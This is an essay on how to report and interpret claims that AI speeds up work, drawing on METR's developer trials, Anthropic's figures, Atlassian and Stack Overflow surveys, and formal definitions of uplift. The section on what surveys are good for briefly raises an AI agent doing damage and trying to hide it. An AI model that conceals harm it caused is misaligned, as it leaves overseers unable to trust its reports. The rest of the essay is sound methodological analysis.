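# Reporting Standards for Claims That AI Helps with Real Work

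## What a claim about AI usefulness has to say

A usefulness claim is a statement that AI made some real work faster, better, cheaper or more valuable, or that it failed to. People who use AI at work, their employers and the researchers who study them all publish such claims. The reported effects vary widely, from a slowdown to a tenfold gain. The claims also tend to leave out details a reader needs to compare them, such as which tool the person used or how long the same job used to take. Reports of clinical trials had a similar problem, and since 1996 medical researchers have addressed it with reporting standards, which are agreed lists of what a report must contain. Most of the measured evidence on AI's usefulness comes from software development.

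Two claims from that field show the difficulty. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (July 2025) that programmers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI. The AI company Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Merging means adding finished code to the company's shared codebase.

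As answers to the question "does AI help programmers?", these look incompatible. But they differ in nearly everything that could differ.

| | Becker and colleagues, July 2025 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 16 open-source developers, with on average five years on the project in question | Anthropic's own engineers |
| Task | 246 bug fixes, features and similar jobs of about two hours each, defined in advance | Whatever code the engineers merged |
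| Tool | Mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Claude models up to Mythos Preview, often working for long stretches alone |
| Comparator | Tasks from the same developers, with AI forbidden | Engineers at the same company in 2024 |
| Outcome measure | Hours per task | Lines of code merged per engineer per day |

The comparator is what the work with AI is compared with, and the outcome measure is the quantity that is said to have changed. Because all five rows differ, nobody can tell from the two headline figures how much of the gap comes from better models and how much from counting lines instead of hours.

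The last row probably matters a good deal because AI can write longer code that does the same job. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what it implies for research output. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, then under a standard economic model eight times the code yields √8, or about 2.8, times the research. Kwa's central estimate is lower, around 2.5, partly because AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Becker and colleagues avoided counting wordier code as extra work by having developers define each task before anyone knew whether AI would be available for it.

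Even Anthropic's baseline is unclear. The body of the essay gives it as 2024, the introduction as 2021 to 2025, and Kwa takes it to be 2021 to 2024. Choosing 2024 or 2021 to 2024 makes little difference, since Anthropic reports that output per engineer stayed flat through 2024. But output was already climbing in 2025, so including that year would raise the baseline.

### The comparison nobody observes

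Every claim that AI is useful compares how some work went with how it would have gone otherwise. If a programmer finishes a task with AI in an hour, the comparison is with that programmer doing the same task without AI, which did not happen.

*Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* defines an effect as a numerical contrast, such as a difference or ratio, between the outcomes of two different actions in the same person or population. If *Y*(AI) is the time a task takes with AI and *Y*(no AI) is the time it takes without, the effect is *Y*(AI) − *Y*(no AI), or one divided by the other. So "the effect of smoking a pack a day" has no meaning until someone names the alternative. Smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking, and can prevent it compared with smoking two packs. Similarly, a new model might save a programmer an hour compared with working unaided, but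 no time compared with using last year's model. *The role of causal inference in health services research II* adds, using the example of hospital readmissions, that one of the two outcomes is always missing because the patients either received the new measure or did not.

"Without AI" is imprecise. Becker and colleagues forbade generative AI in their comparison tasks but permitted search engines, some of which use AI internally. On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could choose not to use it, so strictly speaking the 19% is the effect of being allowed to use AI.

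Someone has to estimate the missing side of the comparison. The easiest way is to ask workers how AI affected their work, but such self-reports can be badly wrong. The developers who took 19% longer with AI believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. A company can instead compare its current work with its past work, as Anthropic did, but then the difference also reflects everything else that changed since 2024, including the staff, the projects and what counts as worth building.

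A randomized trial is a study in which chance decides which people or tasks get AI. Becker and colleagues used the equivalent of a coin flip for nearly every task. With enough tasks, hard and easy ones are split about equally between the two groups, so the tasks without AI show roughly how the others would have gone without it. This works for the group but not for any single task. A trial therefore gives an average effect, the mean difference AI makes across all the people and tasks in the study. If AI halved the time for half of a set of equally long tasks and added 50% to the rest, the average effect would be zero, even though AI made a large difference to every task. Real differences in AI's effect between people, tasks or settings are called heterogeneous effects.

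Sixteen other developers or another run of coin flips would also have given a somewhat different number by chance. A confidence interval is a range that allows for this variation. Researchers usually calculate it so that, if they repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true average. For the 19% result, METR (2026) gives an interval from 2% to 39% longer, which is compatible with either a trivial or a severe slowdown.

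The interval does not account for people and tasks that never entered the study. If they differ from those that did, they can distort the result, which is called a selection effect. METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, had a serious selection effect. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Some who did take part withheld tasks. One told METR of avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it, in case the coin flip ruled AI out. AI would have looked best on those tasks. Randomization makes the comparison fair only among the tasks that developers submit.

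### Units and signs

Claims about speed come in two units that people often confuse. Time change is the percentage by which a task takes more or less time with AI: plus for more, minus for less. Speed factor is the time without AI divided by the time with it, so that anything above 1 is faster. To get from one to the other:

speed factor = 1 ÷ (1 + time change)

with the time change written as a decimal, so that 19% longer gives 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84.

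Two more results help show the range. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, timed freelance programmers writing a simple web server in 2022. Those with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant (a tool that suggests code while the developer directs each step), took 71.17 minutes on average, and those without it took 160.89. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and found a median self-reported speedup from AI of 3 times.

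| Result | Time change | Speed factor | A one-hour task takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues: 19% longer | +19% | 0.84 | 71 minutes |
| No effect | 0% | 1 | 60 minutes |
| METR's second trial, returning developers: 18% less time | −18% | 1.22 | 49 minutes |
| Peng and colleagues: 55.8% less time | −55.8% | 2.26 | 27 minutes |
| METR's survey: three times as fast | −67% | 3 | 20 minutes |

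Anthropic's eightfold figure has no row, because it counts lines of code and says nothing direct about how long any given task took.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "faster", which can refer to less time or to higher speed. Peng and colleagues describe their result as "55.8% faster", meaning 55.8% less time. A 55.8% increase in speed would cut the time by only 36%. The programmers with Copilot worked at 2.26 times the speed of the others, an increase of 126%. Later in the paper, Peng and colleagues compare the measured 55.8% with participants' guess that Copilot raised productivity by 35%, and conclude that participants underestimated the effect. But if participants meant 35% more output per hour, their guess amounts to only 26% less time, and they underestimated the effect by more than the comparison of 35% with 55.8% suggests.

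The speed factor also doesn't rise evenly with the percentage of time saved. Peng and colleagues report a confidence interval of 21% to 89% less time, which looks much wider when converted to speed factors of 1.3 to 9.1. When the time saved is already large, a few more percentage points can greatly increase the speed factor. For example, going from 90% less time to 95% less doubles it from 10 to 20.

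Averages of speed factors mislead for a related reason. Suppose a programmer has two one-hour tasks, and AI cuts one to six minutes but doesn't speed up the other. The speed factors are 10 and 1, which average 5.5. But the two hours of work now take 66 minutes, an overall speed factor of only 1.8. A programmer who remembers only the task that AI sped up will report a factor of 10.

METR's post on its second trial reported "a speedup of -18%" for the ten developers who returned, meaning that tasks took 18% less time. The minus sign follows the usual convention for time change, but "speedup" already gives the direction, so a reader who applies both would conclude that the developers slowed down. In their first paper, Becker and colleagues mostly used the word without the sign, and acknowledged in a footnote that calling a percentage change in time a speedup or slowdown was "a mild abuse of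 language".

Some readers got the direction right but still misreported the result. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complained of posts that presented the second trial as showing an 18% productivity boost. Taking 18% less time would mean completing 22% more tasks per hour. More importantly, the confidence interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more, and METR had called the data unreliable. Writing "tasks took 18% less time" instead of "−18%" makes the figure very hard to misread.

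### Who relies on these claims

Employers use claims about AI usefulness to decide what to buy and how many people to hire. In January 2026, the business magazine Fortune published *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026), with a headline about tasks taking 20% longer. The headline did not mention that the tools in the experiment dated from the first half of 2025, which an executive deciding on a 2026 budget would have wanted to know.

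It matters to workers whether faster work means fewer jobs or more output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI raised coding productivity without a proportionate change in software output or employment. A claim about coding speed is therefore a poor guide to output or employment.

A single number perhaps matters most to forecasters and to people who judge whether AI is speeding up AI research. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document that Anthropic published for the model in April 2026, reports that technical staff estimated their productivity uplift at about 4, meaning they were about four times as productive with AI as without it. Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the overall pace of its progress, because research also needs computing power and gains on individual tasks do not produce equal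 gains in overall progress. It estimated that a doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift it observed.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* reaches a very different estimate from the same 4. Redwood, an AI safety research group, says one straightforward reading of the figure is that AI helps as much as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. Under that reading, a doubling would need an uplift of only about 5.3. The forecaster who wrote the post did not believe the 4 and guessed about 1.55 instead, but would have cut a median forecast for automated coding from four years away to about 1.3 years if the 4 were true.

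Some of this is a real disagreement about how research works, but some of it may arise only because the two sides define "uplift" differently. The term has at least three definitions. Redwood's complaints were about basic details: what the question was and how long people spent answering it. Anthropic later described a March poll in which 130 research staff compared their output with what they would have produced without any AI model, on projects they would have been doing anyway. It added that the true uplift was probably somewhat lower. Two sentences giving these details in April would have removed much of the guesswork.

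### Reporting well and doing well

A reporting guideline is an agreed list of what a report must state. It does not prescribe how to do the work. *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms* (Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues, 2020) describes this list as the minimum a reader needs to understand what researchers did and found. It quotes the statistician Douglas Altman: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done". *Transparent and accurate reporting increases reliability, utility, and impact of your research* adds that the items reflect, in particular, whatever might introduce bias. The rows of the first table above are obvious candidates for a list covering usefulness claims.

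A weak study can still be fully reported. In its account of its second trial, METR describes the missing developers and tasks, the cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and the unreliable time records, and calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup had grown. Readers can therefore see how little to rely on the result. By contrast, outsiders had no way to find out whether Anthropic had carefully run the staff survey in the April system card.

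For this reason, Logullo and colleagues object to using checklists to score papers. Researchers who do this disagree about the pass mark. One might call a paper well reported if it covers 70% of the items, while another requires 80%. Two papers with the same score may also omit quite different items. Worse, some researchers treat the score as a measure of the quality of the study itself.

A checklist also depends on the honesty and competence of whoever fills it in. *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals* found that only about 7% of the self-described randomized trials in its sample met the criteria for real randomization. An earlier group had asked the investigators in 77 such trials how they assigned patients and judged two of the trials authentic, though an editor who checked only that each report stated it was randomized would have passed all 77.

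## Personal accounts and surveys

The simplest claim about AI's usefulness is one person's account of their own work. A programmer who took part in the 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues published an unusually complete one on domenic.me. The programmer maintains jsdom, a project that reproduces much of a web browser's engine in JavaScript and that many people use for automated testing. It has just over a million lines of code, and the programmer, who took it over in 2012, is now its only active maintainer.

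For the trial, the maintainer picked 19 tasks from jsdom's backlog that each looked likely to take two hours or less, including bug fixes, small features and tests for known bugs. Nine were randomly assigned to allow AI and ten to prohibit it. The work took a total of 31.25 hours, on weekends between 15 March and 20 April 2025, and the times came from screen recordings. METR paid the maintainer $150 an hour.

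On the AI tasks, the maintainer mostly used the agent mode of the code editor Cursor, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro or whatever model Cursor chose. The maintainer also tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had just come out as a preview, but gave up on it because a networking problem on Windows kept it from reaching the test server. The maintainer worked at Google, which barred staff from using most outside coding tools at work, and so had hardly used coding agents before.

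The maintainer spent a lot of time correcting the models' output. The models wrote tests that broke the project's conventions, even though neighbouring folders had many correct examples. They were also surprisingly bad at turning web specifications into code. The maintainer suspected that they were reproducing outdated versions from their training data, and at one point Gemini kept adding a constant that is not in the specification. Agents also got stuck on tasks as simple as alphabetising filenames.

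A reader can use these details to work out where the account applies. The maintainer blames the slowdown mainly on the size and age of the codebase, their own familiarity with it, and unreliable models. Someone who starts a small project from scratch with a current agent has little reason to expect the same slowdown. For almost every job, the maintainer also links to the resulting code and a written report on how the work went, so a sceptic can check the account.

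Public posts usually give far less detail. If a programmer writes only that Claude made them ten times faster, readers don't know which Claude model it was, how well the programmer knew the code, how many other jobs went badly or what the speed was compared with. Even the jsdom account has an unusual baseline. The maintainer worked without distractions because someone would watch the recordings, and ordinary work without AI may well be slower than that.

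Even when a personal account describes the project and the tool, it can be hard to interpret if it omits the user's experience with the tool. For *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues interviewed 27 pairs of developers at a large software company. Both members of a pair had the same manager, programming language and seniority, and both had GitHub Copilot. The typical frequent user had opened it on 33 days in about eight weeks, and the typical infrequent user on 5.5. Frequent users more often treated Copilot as a collaborator and tried again when it failed, while infrequent users more often treated it as a feature and gave up on it. The interviews don't show whether persistence made Copilot useful or early success made people persist. Either way, two such colleagues could write honest but contradictory posts about using the same tool on the same code.

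### Which accounts people publish

One of the jsdom tasks done with AI took four hours and seven minutes, though the maintainer had expected it to take 30 minutes. A post about that task alone would have suggested that AI made an expert eight times slower. The maintainer also fixed a bug without AI in six minutes instead of the expected 20. If AI had been randomly allowed for that task, a post about it could have suggested that AI tripled a programmer's speed.

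People who post about using AI tend to describe surprising tasks rather than ordinary ones. They are also less likely to post at all if they noticed little effect, because that makes a dull post. Readers then share the most striking posts, and anyone who sells AI tools or training has a reason to repeat the successes.

Personal accounts can give a badly distorted picture of a tool when people with extreme results are more likely to write about it. Suppose 1,000 programmers try a new tool. It makes 20 of them at least five times as fast, sets another 20 back by several days, and makes little difference to the remaining 960. If half of the people with extreme results write about them, and one in a hundred of the others do, about 30 posts will appear. Twenty of them will describe extreme results, though only 4% of the programmers had such results. Reading more posts doesn't correct the distortion,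 because they are all selected in the same way.

The distortion may also reinforce itself. Miller and colleagues cite earlier research in which success stories in online communities raised developers' confidence in AI tools and widely reported failures made them cautious. The accounts people read therefore probably affect how they use a tool and what they later write about it.

The jsdom essay and *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, by another participant, are themselves products of selection, since both were written after the trial's surprising result. The other participant says they now have less confidence in the feeling of working faster with AI. Both writers could compare their impressions with a measurement, which most people who post about AI can't do. The jsdom maintainer remembers the AI tasks as more fun, and trusts the average over 246 tasks more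 than any guess about how particular tasks would otherwise have gone.

### METR's 2026 survey

A survey can reach people who would never have written a post. The median speedup of 3 times mentioned earlier comes from a survey METR ran between February and April 2026. Of the 349 people whose answers it used, 129 worked or studied at universities, 87 were software engineers, 71 did research elsewhere and 48 were founders or managers. On average, they had programmed for 12 years, used AI for programming for 19 months and used coding agents for seven months.

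METR asked one question about speed, meaning how much longer people's tasks would have taken without AI. It asked three about value, which it defined as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". In paraphrase, the value questions were:

- How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- If your team replaced you with copies of you who had no AI, how many would it have to hire?
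- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

The three medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, well below the 3 times for speed. METR had expected speed to be higher than value, because people use AI for extra tasks they would otherwise not have thought worth doing.

On one of the value questions, respondents also estimated the past and the future, with medians of 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. They gave all three estimates in a single sitting in 2026, and the first relies on memory, so the rise is not a trend measured over time. METR notes that 1.3 roughly matches what the developers in its 2025 trial believed about their own speed. Those developers were actually slower with AI, so the match gives little reason to trust the 1.3 figure.

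METR asked about value in three ways, which let it check people's answers against each other. Somebody who would have needed two months to do a month's work without AI should also say that they would have produced half the value. Individual answers correlated moderately, but the medians for these two questions differed noticeably. METR removed 10 of the original 359 respondents for answers that were impossible or badly inconsistent. About two-thirds of respondents triggered at least one warning flag, most often for working hours that added up to far more than 100%. The cutoff for removal made little difference to most results, but it could change the median for speed, so the median of 3 is less reliable than it looks.

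The larger problem is that METR used a convenience sample, made up of people it could easily reach through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed responded. METR suspects that people who finish such a survey have thought about AI more than most, or hold unusual views on it. It paid about 70% of the participants, $200 on average, which may have brought in some people with no strong opinion. But half of the sample regularly used Claude Code, and people who used AI more reported larger gains. The median of 3 describes these 349 people and is a poor estimate for programmers in general.

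METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of AI's value of any group. They know about the trial in which developers misjudged their own speed, and may have corrected for that error. They may also have overcorrected, or simply do work that AI helps less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. Low estimates of value are compatible with large time savings on particular tasks. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times for seven technical staff on tasks they did with Claude Code.

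METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two of the value questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both were overstating their gains. It doubted two more because their descriptions didn't fit what agents can do. One probably did have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity, not value. It had too little information to judge the last two. METR therefore confirmed none of the seven claims, which is a reason to discount the highest reported gains, though it doesn't establish whether the other 342 answers were accurate.

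People who produce twice as much with AI should be willing to give up a lot to keep it. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak support. Nobody had to pay, some people named more than their entire estimated wage, and an AI model estimated the salaries from each person's employer and location. Employers also get most of the benefit when an employee produces more.

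### Did the time saved fall from 2025 to 2026?

METR's respondents believed that AI had become more useful to them over the year to March 2026, but a larger survey seems to show the opposite. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of developers saving ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The figures come from Atlassian, which sells software, including AI tools, to development teams.

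Before reading this as a trend, one has to check that Atlassian put the same question to the same kind of people. It has a history of comparing answers to different questions. Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025) prints the answers for 2024 and 2025 next to each other:

| Year | Topic of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | How much AI tools improved productivity | Not at all 30%, slightly 32%, moderately 22%, very 11%, extremely 5% |
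| 2025 | Hours a week saved with AI | Under 4: 1%; 4–10: 31%; 11–20: 46%; 21–30: 19%; over 30: 3% |

Atlassian describes the 2024 result as only 38% of developers saving any time at all. That figure includes those who answered "moderately", "very" or "extremely", but leaves out the 32% who answered "slightly". Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* presents the 38% beside a figure of 99% for 2025 as evidence of how quickly the job is changing. The 99% includes everyone who chose four hours or more. Most of the apparent increase could come from the change of question.

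The 2025 answer options have no category for people who saved nothing or lost time, and three of the five categories are above ten hours. Few developers record the hours they save, and someone guessing may assume the middle category is the normal answer. The middle category was 11 to 20 hours, and 46% chose it.

A survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities provides evidence that Atlassian's figure of 68% was too high. Its *LLM industry survey* (2025) found that half of technical workers used large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, for two hours a week or less. Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,963 people between January and March 2025, and Atlassian ran its survey that same March. If both results held for the same population, at least 18% of it would have saved more than ten hours a week from at most two hours of use, which would require working at least six times as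 fast as usual while using AI. Rethink Priorities covered a wider range of technical jobs, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The sample did change between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 Atlassian surveyed 3,500 people in six countries, half of them managers. In 2026, according to the Swiss news site Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), it surveyed more than 1,100 developers and around 400 leaders. Samples of this size don't produce a 42-point drop by chance, but a different way of recruiting people might. Inside IT gives neither the wording of the 2026 question nor its answer categories. (It also puts the new figure at 25%, not 26%.)

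If Atlassian changed the answer categories between the two surveys, for example by adding one for no time saved, we may learn nothing about AI from the fall. If it kept them, whatever inflated the 2025 answers should have inflated the 2026 answers too, so the fall needs another explanation. One possibility is the time it takes to check AI's work, since 65% of developers in the 2026 survey reported extra effort reviewing AI-generated code. Another is that people who now use AI for everything have lost their sense of how long the work used to take.

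Even a real fall would not mean that AI had stopped helping. In the same survey, 87% agreed that AI tools helped them write and deliver code faster. The 26% figure counts a developer who saves nine hours a week the same as one who saves none, so a modest drop in hours saved across many people can cause a large drop in the percentage. For now, the two percentages are best treated as separate snapshots, and the earlier one as doubtful.

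### How wording shapes the answers

Another result from Atlassian's 2026 survey shows how easily "no effect" can be reported as "harm". InfoQ reports that only 28% of developers noticed less friction in their work than before AI. Inside IT reports that 72% agreed there was more friction. The two figures add up to 100%, so Inside IT appears to have counted everyone who didn't report less friction as reporting more, including developers who noticed no change.

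When a survey asks people whether they agree that AI made them more productive, those who disagree may have been slowed down or may have noticed no difference. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), run by the question-and-answer site for programmers, 12,823 people responded to the statement "AI agents have increased my productivity". About 69% agreed, 20% were neutral and 11% disagreed. The 11% can include developers for whom agents made no difference, so the share who were slowed down can't be calculated from the published answers.

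*Survey Questions*, from Google's software development research programme DORA, contains a better version. It asked how AI had affected people's productivity in the last three months, with seven possible answers from "extremely decreased" through "no impact" to "extremely increased". This separates harm from no effect and specifies the period. However, the answers don't show how large the change was, since one person may choose "moderately increased" for a 10% gain and another for a doubling. METR solves that problem by asking for a number, but many people find the number hard to estimate.

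A survey's summary sometimes doesn't match the question asked. Stack Overflow also asked whether AI had changed how people did their development work in the past year, and 52% answered yes, either somewhat or to a great extent. The company reported this as 52% agreeing that AI had "had a positive effect on their productivity". But the question didn't ask whether the change was for the better, so a developer who now spends half the day fixing AI's mistakes could also have answered yes.

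Atlassian's figure for managers in 2025 is even harder to interpret, because its report variously describes the same 70% as managers who saved more than a quarter of their own time, managers who believed AI saved their developers more than a quarter of theirs, and managers whose team "as a whole" saved ten or more hours a week. In a team of eight, ten hours is an hour and a quarter per person.

Changing a survey's answer options can by itself create an apparent trend. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year", although the 2025 report gives 33%. In 2025 respondents chose between degrees of trust and distrust, but in 2026 they chose between statements such as trusting AI when they could easily verify the output (48%) or trusting it for low-risk tasks only (16%). Someone who trusts AI only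 with low-risk tasks might well have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025, yet counts towards the 87% in 2026. Trust may have risen, but the comparison can't show by how much.

Readers can allow for a changed survey question if they know about it. Our World in Data, a research site, uses the Stack Overflow surveys to chart developers' use of AI. In a few sentences, it gives the old and new wording and warns that respondents may not represent developers worldwide, because frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey.

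### What surveys are good for

METR recommends more surveys, mainly for practical reasons, even though its own trial did much to discredit self-reports. Surveys are cheap, cover many kinds of work at once and are easy to run inside a major AI company. Trials are expensive and may become more so, because as AI improves, people have to do more extra work on the tasks where they can't use it.

Surveys can also ask about things that are hard to learn any other way, such as which tasks people choose not to give to AI, or whether an agent has ever done damage and tried to hide it. Some comparisons may also hold even if respondents exaggerate. For example, a finding that speed rose more than value still holds if respondents overstate both by about the same factor, though they may not.

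METR mainly advises AI companies to define carefully what they are asking about, and to ask about value instead of speed. It also suggests asking managers or in-house productivity researchers, who might be less biased than the people doing the work. Asking managers would help only if they have their own evidence. In Atlassian's 2025 survey, managers' answers almost matched developers', which could mean that both were right or that managers were repeating what their teams had told them.

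Two of METR's other ideas would give respondents more reason to answer carefully. METR could take AI away for a month from some of the people who name a price for giving it up, so that their answers have consequences. It could also survey the same people again in March 2027 and compare the gain they report then with the 2.5-fold gain they had forecast for that date. Even if the two figures matched, respondents might have exaggerated both by the same amount.

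## Three ways to define the gain

When AI makes some kinds of work quick, people do more of them. A researcher who can now build an interactive dashboard in twenty minutes may build one for every dataset, even if none matters much to the project. How much faster AI has made this researcher depends on whether the dashboards count. In a May 2026 note, METR distinguished three measures of the gain, or uplift. These measures can differ widely even if people time their work perfectly and report it honestly.

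The old tasks are what a person would do on a typical day if AI didn't exist. The new tasks are what the same person does on a typical day with AI available, including anything they still do by hand.

- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the time the new tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
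- Uplift in value is the value a person produces with AI, divided by the value they produce without it, when they choose their own tasks both times.

### A worked example

A person works eight hours a day on two kinds of task, A and B, and each task takes an hour. A day's work is worth √(A × B), where A and B are the number of each completed, so a day spent on only one kind is worth nothing. The best the person can do is four of each.

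AI then cuts the time for each A to a quarter of an hour and leaves the time for B unchanged. With this value formula, splitting the day equally is still best. Four hours on each gives 16 A and 4 B, worth √64 = 8, while moving an hour from either task to the other lowers the value to about 7.7.

| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks: 4 A and 4 B | 8 hours | 5 hours | 1.6 |
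| Value of an eight-hour day | 4 | 8 | 2.0 |
| New tasks: 16 A and 4 B | 20 hours | 8 hours | 2.5 |

If the person looks at the day's finished work and asks how long it would have taken without AI, they will report a factor of 2.5. If they remember an ordinary day from before AI and work out how long it would take now, they will report 1.6. The gap widens as A gets faster:

| Speed factor on A | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
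|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |

Uplift on old tasks can never reach 2 here, because the four B still take four hours. Uplift on new tasks has no ceiling.

METR's survey question about speed concerned uplift on new tasks, so its median answer should be higher than the medians for value, and it was (3, compared with 1.4 to 2). METR was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. It was thinking of academics who spend four hours of a 40-hour week on a small website that would take 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, that week's work would take 36 + 120 = 156 hours, an uplift of 3.9, even though AI didn't speed up the other 36 hours of work.

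### The formulas

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, the technical note that accompanies METR's, write the measures for any number of kinds of task:

uplift on old tasks = Σ t⁰ⱼ x⁰ⱼ ÷ Σ t¹ⱼ x⁰ⱼ

uplift on new tasks = Σ t⁰ⱼ x¹ⱼ ÷ Σ t¹ⱼ x¹ⱼ

uplift in value = u(x¹) ÷ u(x⁰)

*j* labels a kind of task, *t* is the time one such task takes, and *x* is the number the person completes. The superscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after AI, and are not powers. Σ means the sum over all kinds of task, so Σ t⁰ⱼ x¹ⱼ is the time the new tasks would take at the old speeds, which is 20 hours in the example. Without the *j*, x⁰ and x¹ are the complete lists of tasks, and *u* is the function that turns a list into a value, such as √(A × B).

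Dividing one value by another makes sense if value has a natural unit, such as profit or the number of papers published. If a person can only say which of two days was better, Cunningham and Whitfill measure value in time instead. They write e(t, ū) for the least time needed to reach the value ū when tasks take times *t*. Uplift in value is then e(t⁰, ū) ÷ e(t¹, ū). In the example, reaching a value of 8 takes at least 16 hours without AI (8 A and 8 B) and 8 hours with it, so the uplift is again 2.

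### Why value lies in between

Under certain assumptions, uplift in value can't be lower than uplift on old tasks or higher than uplift on new tasks.

For the lower limit, suppose the person uses AI but keeps the old mix of tasks. The old day's work now takes five hours, so in eight hours they can do 1.6 times as much of it. That is 6.4 A and 6.4 B, worth 6.4, or 1.6 times the old value. They switch to 16 A and 4 B only because that mix is worth more.

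To find the upper limit, suppose the person loses AI but keeps the new mix. The new day's work would take 20 hours, so in eight hours they could do 1/2.5 of it. That is 6.4 A and 1.6 B, worth 3.2. They could have chosen this mix before AI, but they chose four of each, worth 4. The old value is therefore at least the new value divided by 2.5, and the uplift in value is at most 2.5.

Both steps assume that people divide their time to get the most value and know how much AI speeds up each task. They also assume that doing 1.6 times as much of everything is worth 1.6 times as much, which Cunningham and Whitfill write as u(αx) = αu(x) for any positive number α. Finally, they assume that working hours and what people value stay the same.

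One can also see the reason in how many A tasks the person does. When each took an hour, they stopped at four, so a fifth was worth less than an hour to them. Now that each takes 15 minutes, they do sixteen, and the last is barely worth the 15 minutes. Uplift on new tasks counts all twelve extra A tasks at a full hour each, which is too much, while uplift on old tasks counts none of them.

Statisticians who measure inflation have the same problem, since people buy more of whatever becomes relatively cheap. They can compare what last year's shopping basket costs at each year's prices, which gives a Laspeyres index, or do the same with this year's basket, which gives a Paasche index. If we treat hours as money and the time a task takes as its price, uplift on old tasks is one divided by the Laspeyres index, and uplift on new tasks is one divided by the Paasche index. The ordering follows from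 a result the economist Konüs published in 1924.

*The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) recommends taking the geometric mean of the two indexes when they are not too far apart. In the worked example this gives √(1.6 × 2.5) = 2.0, which equals the uplift in value because the method is exact for value formulas like √(A × B). So if a report gives the uplift on both old and new tasks, readers can often estimate the uplift in value even if nobody measured value.

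### Where the order breaks down

The National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002) warns that the usual order of the two price indexes doesn't necessarily hold, though it does in most cases. The same is true of uplift, and a small change can reverse the order. Suppose the person keeps doing four A a day out of habit and puts all the saved time into B. The new day's 4 A and 7 B would take 11 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 1.38, lower than the 1.6 on old tasks. METR lists several reasons why people might not divide their time in the best way, including wrong beliefs about where AI helps and a wish to learn a tool that isn't yet worth using.

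Value may also grow more slowly than the amount of work. If a day were worth the fourth root of A × B instead of the square root, the person would make the same choices, but the value would rise only from 2 to 2.83, a factor of 1.41, which is below the uplift on old tasks. Measured in time, uplift in value would still be 2. Slower growth in value may be one reason the answers to METR's survey questions about months of work and fraction of value don't match, since they agree only if value grows in proportion to work.

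Changes in quality cause a different problem, because the formulas treat an A made with AI as identical to one made by hand. If an A made with AI were worth only a quarter as much, 16 of them would be worth four made by hand, and the person would have gained nothing. The two time measures would still show gains of 1.6 and 2.5. One solution is to count the time until the work is as good as it would have been by hand, including any repairs.

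Some people use AI for tasks they could not have done without it. Anthropic (2025), in a study of its own staff, quotes an engineer who built a complex user interface with Claude and "would not have been able to do it" otherwise. For such tasks, the time without AI is infinite or undefined, and so is the uplift.

Tasks that merely took too much effort before AI are nearly as bad. METR calls something people do only because AI has made it easy a "Cadillac task", by analogy with people buying Cadillacs if they cost the same as Toyotas. *Formal Uplift* reports that one of its two authors began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, but the author had built almost no apps before, which suggests that they were never worth much. Cunningham and Whitfill think such tasks partly explain why workers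 report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

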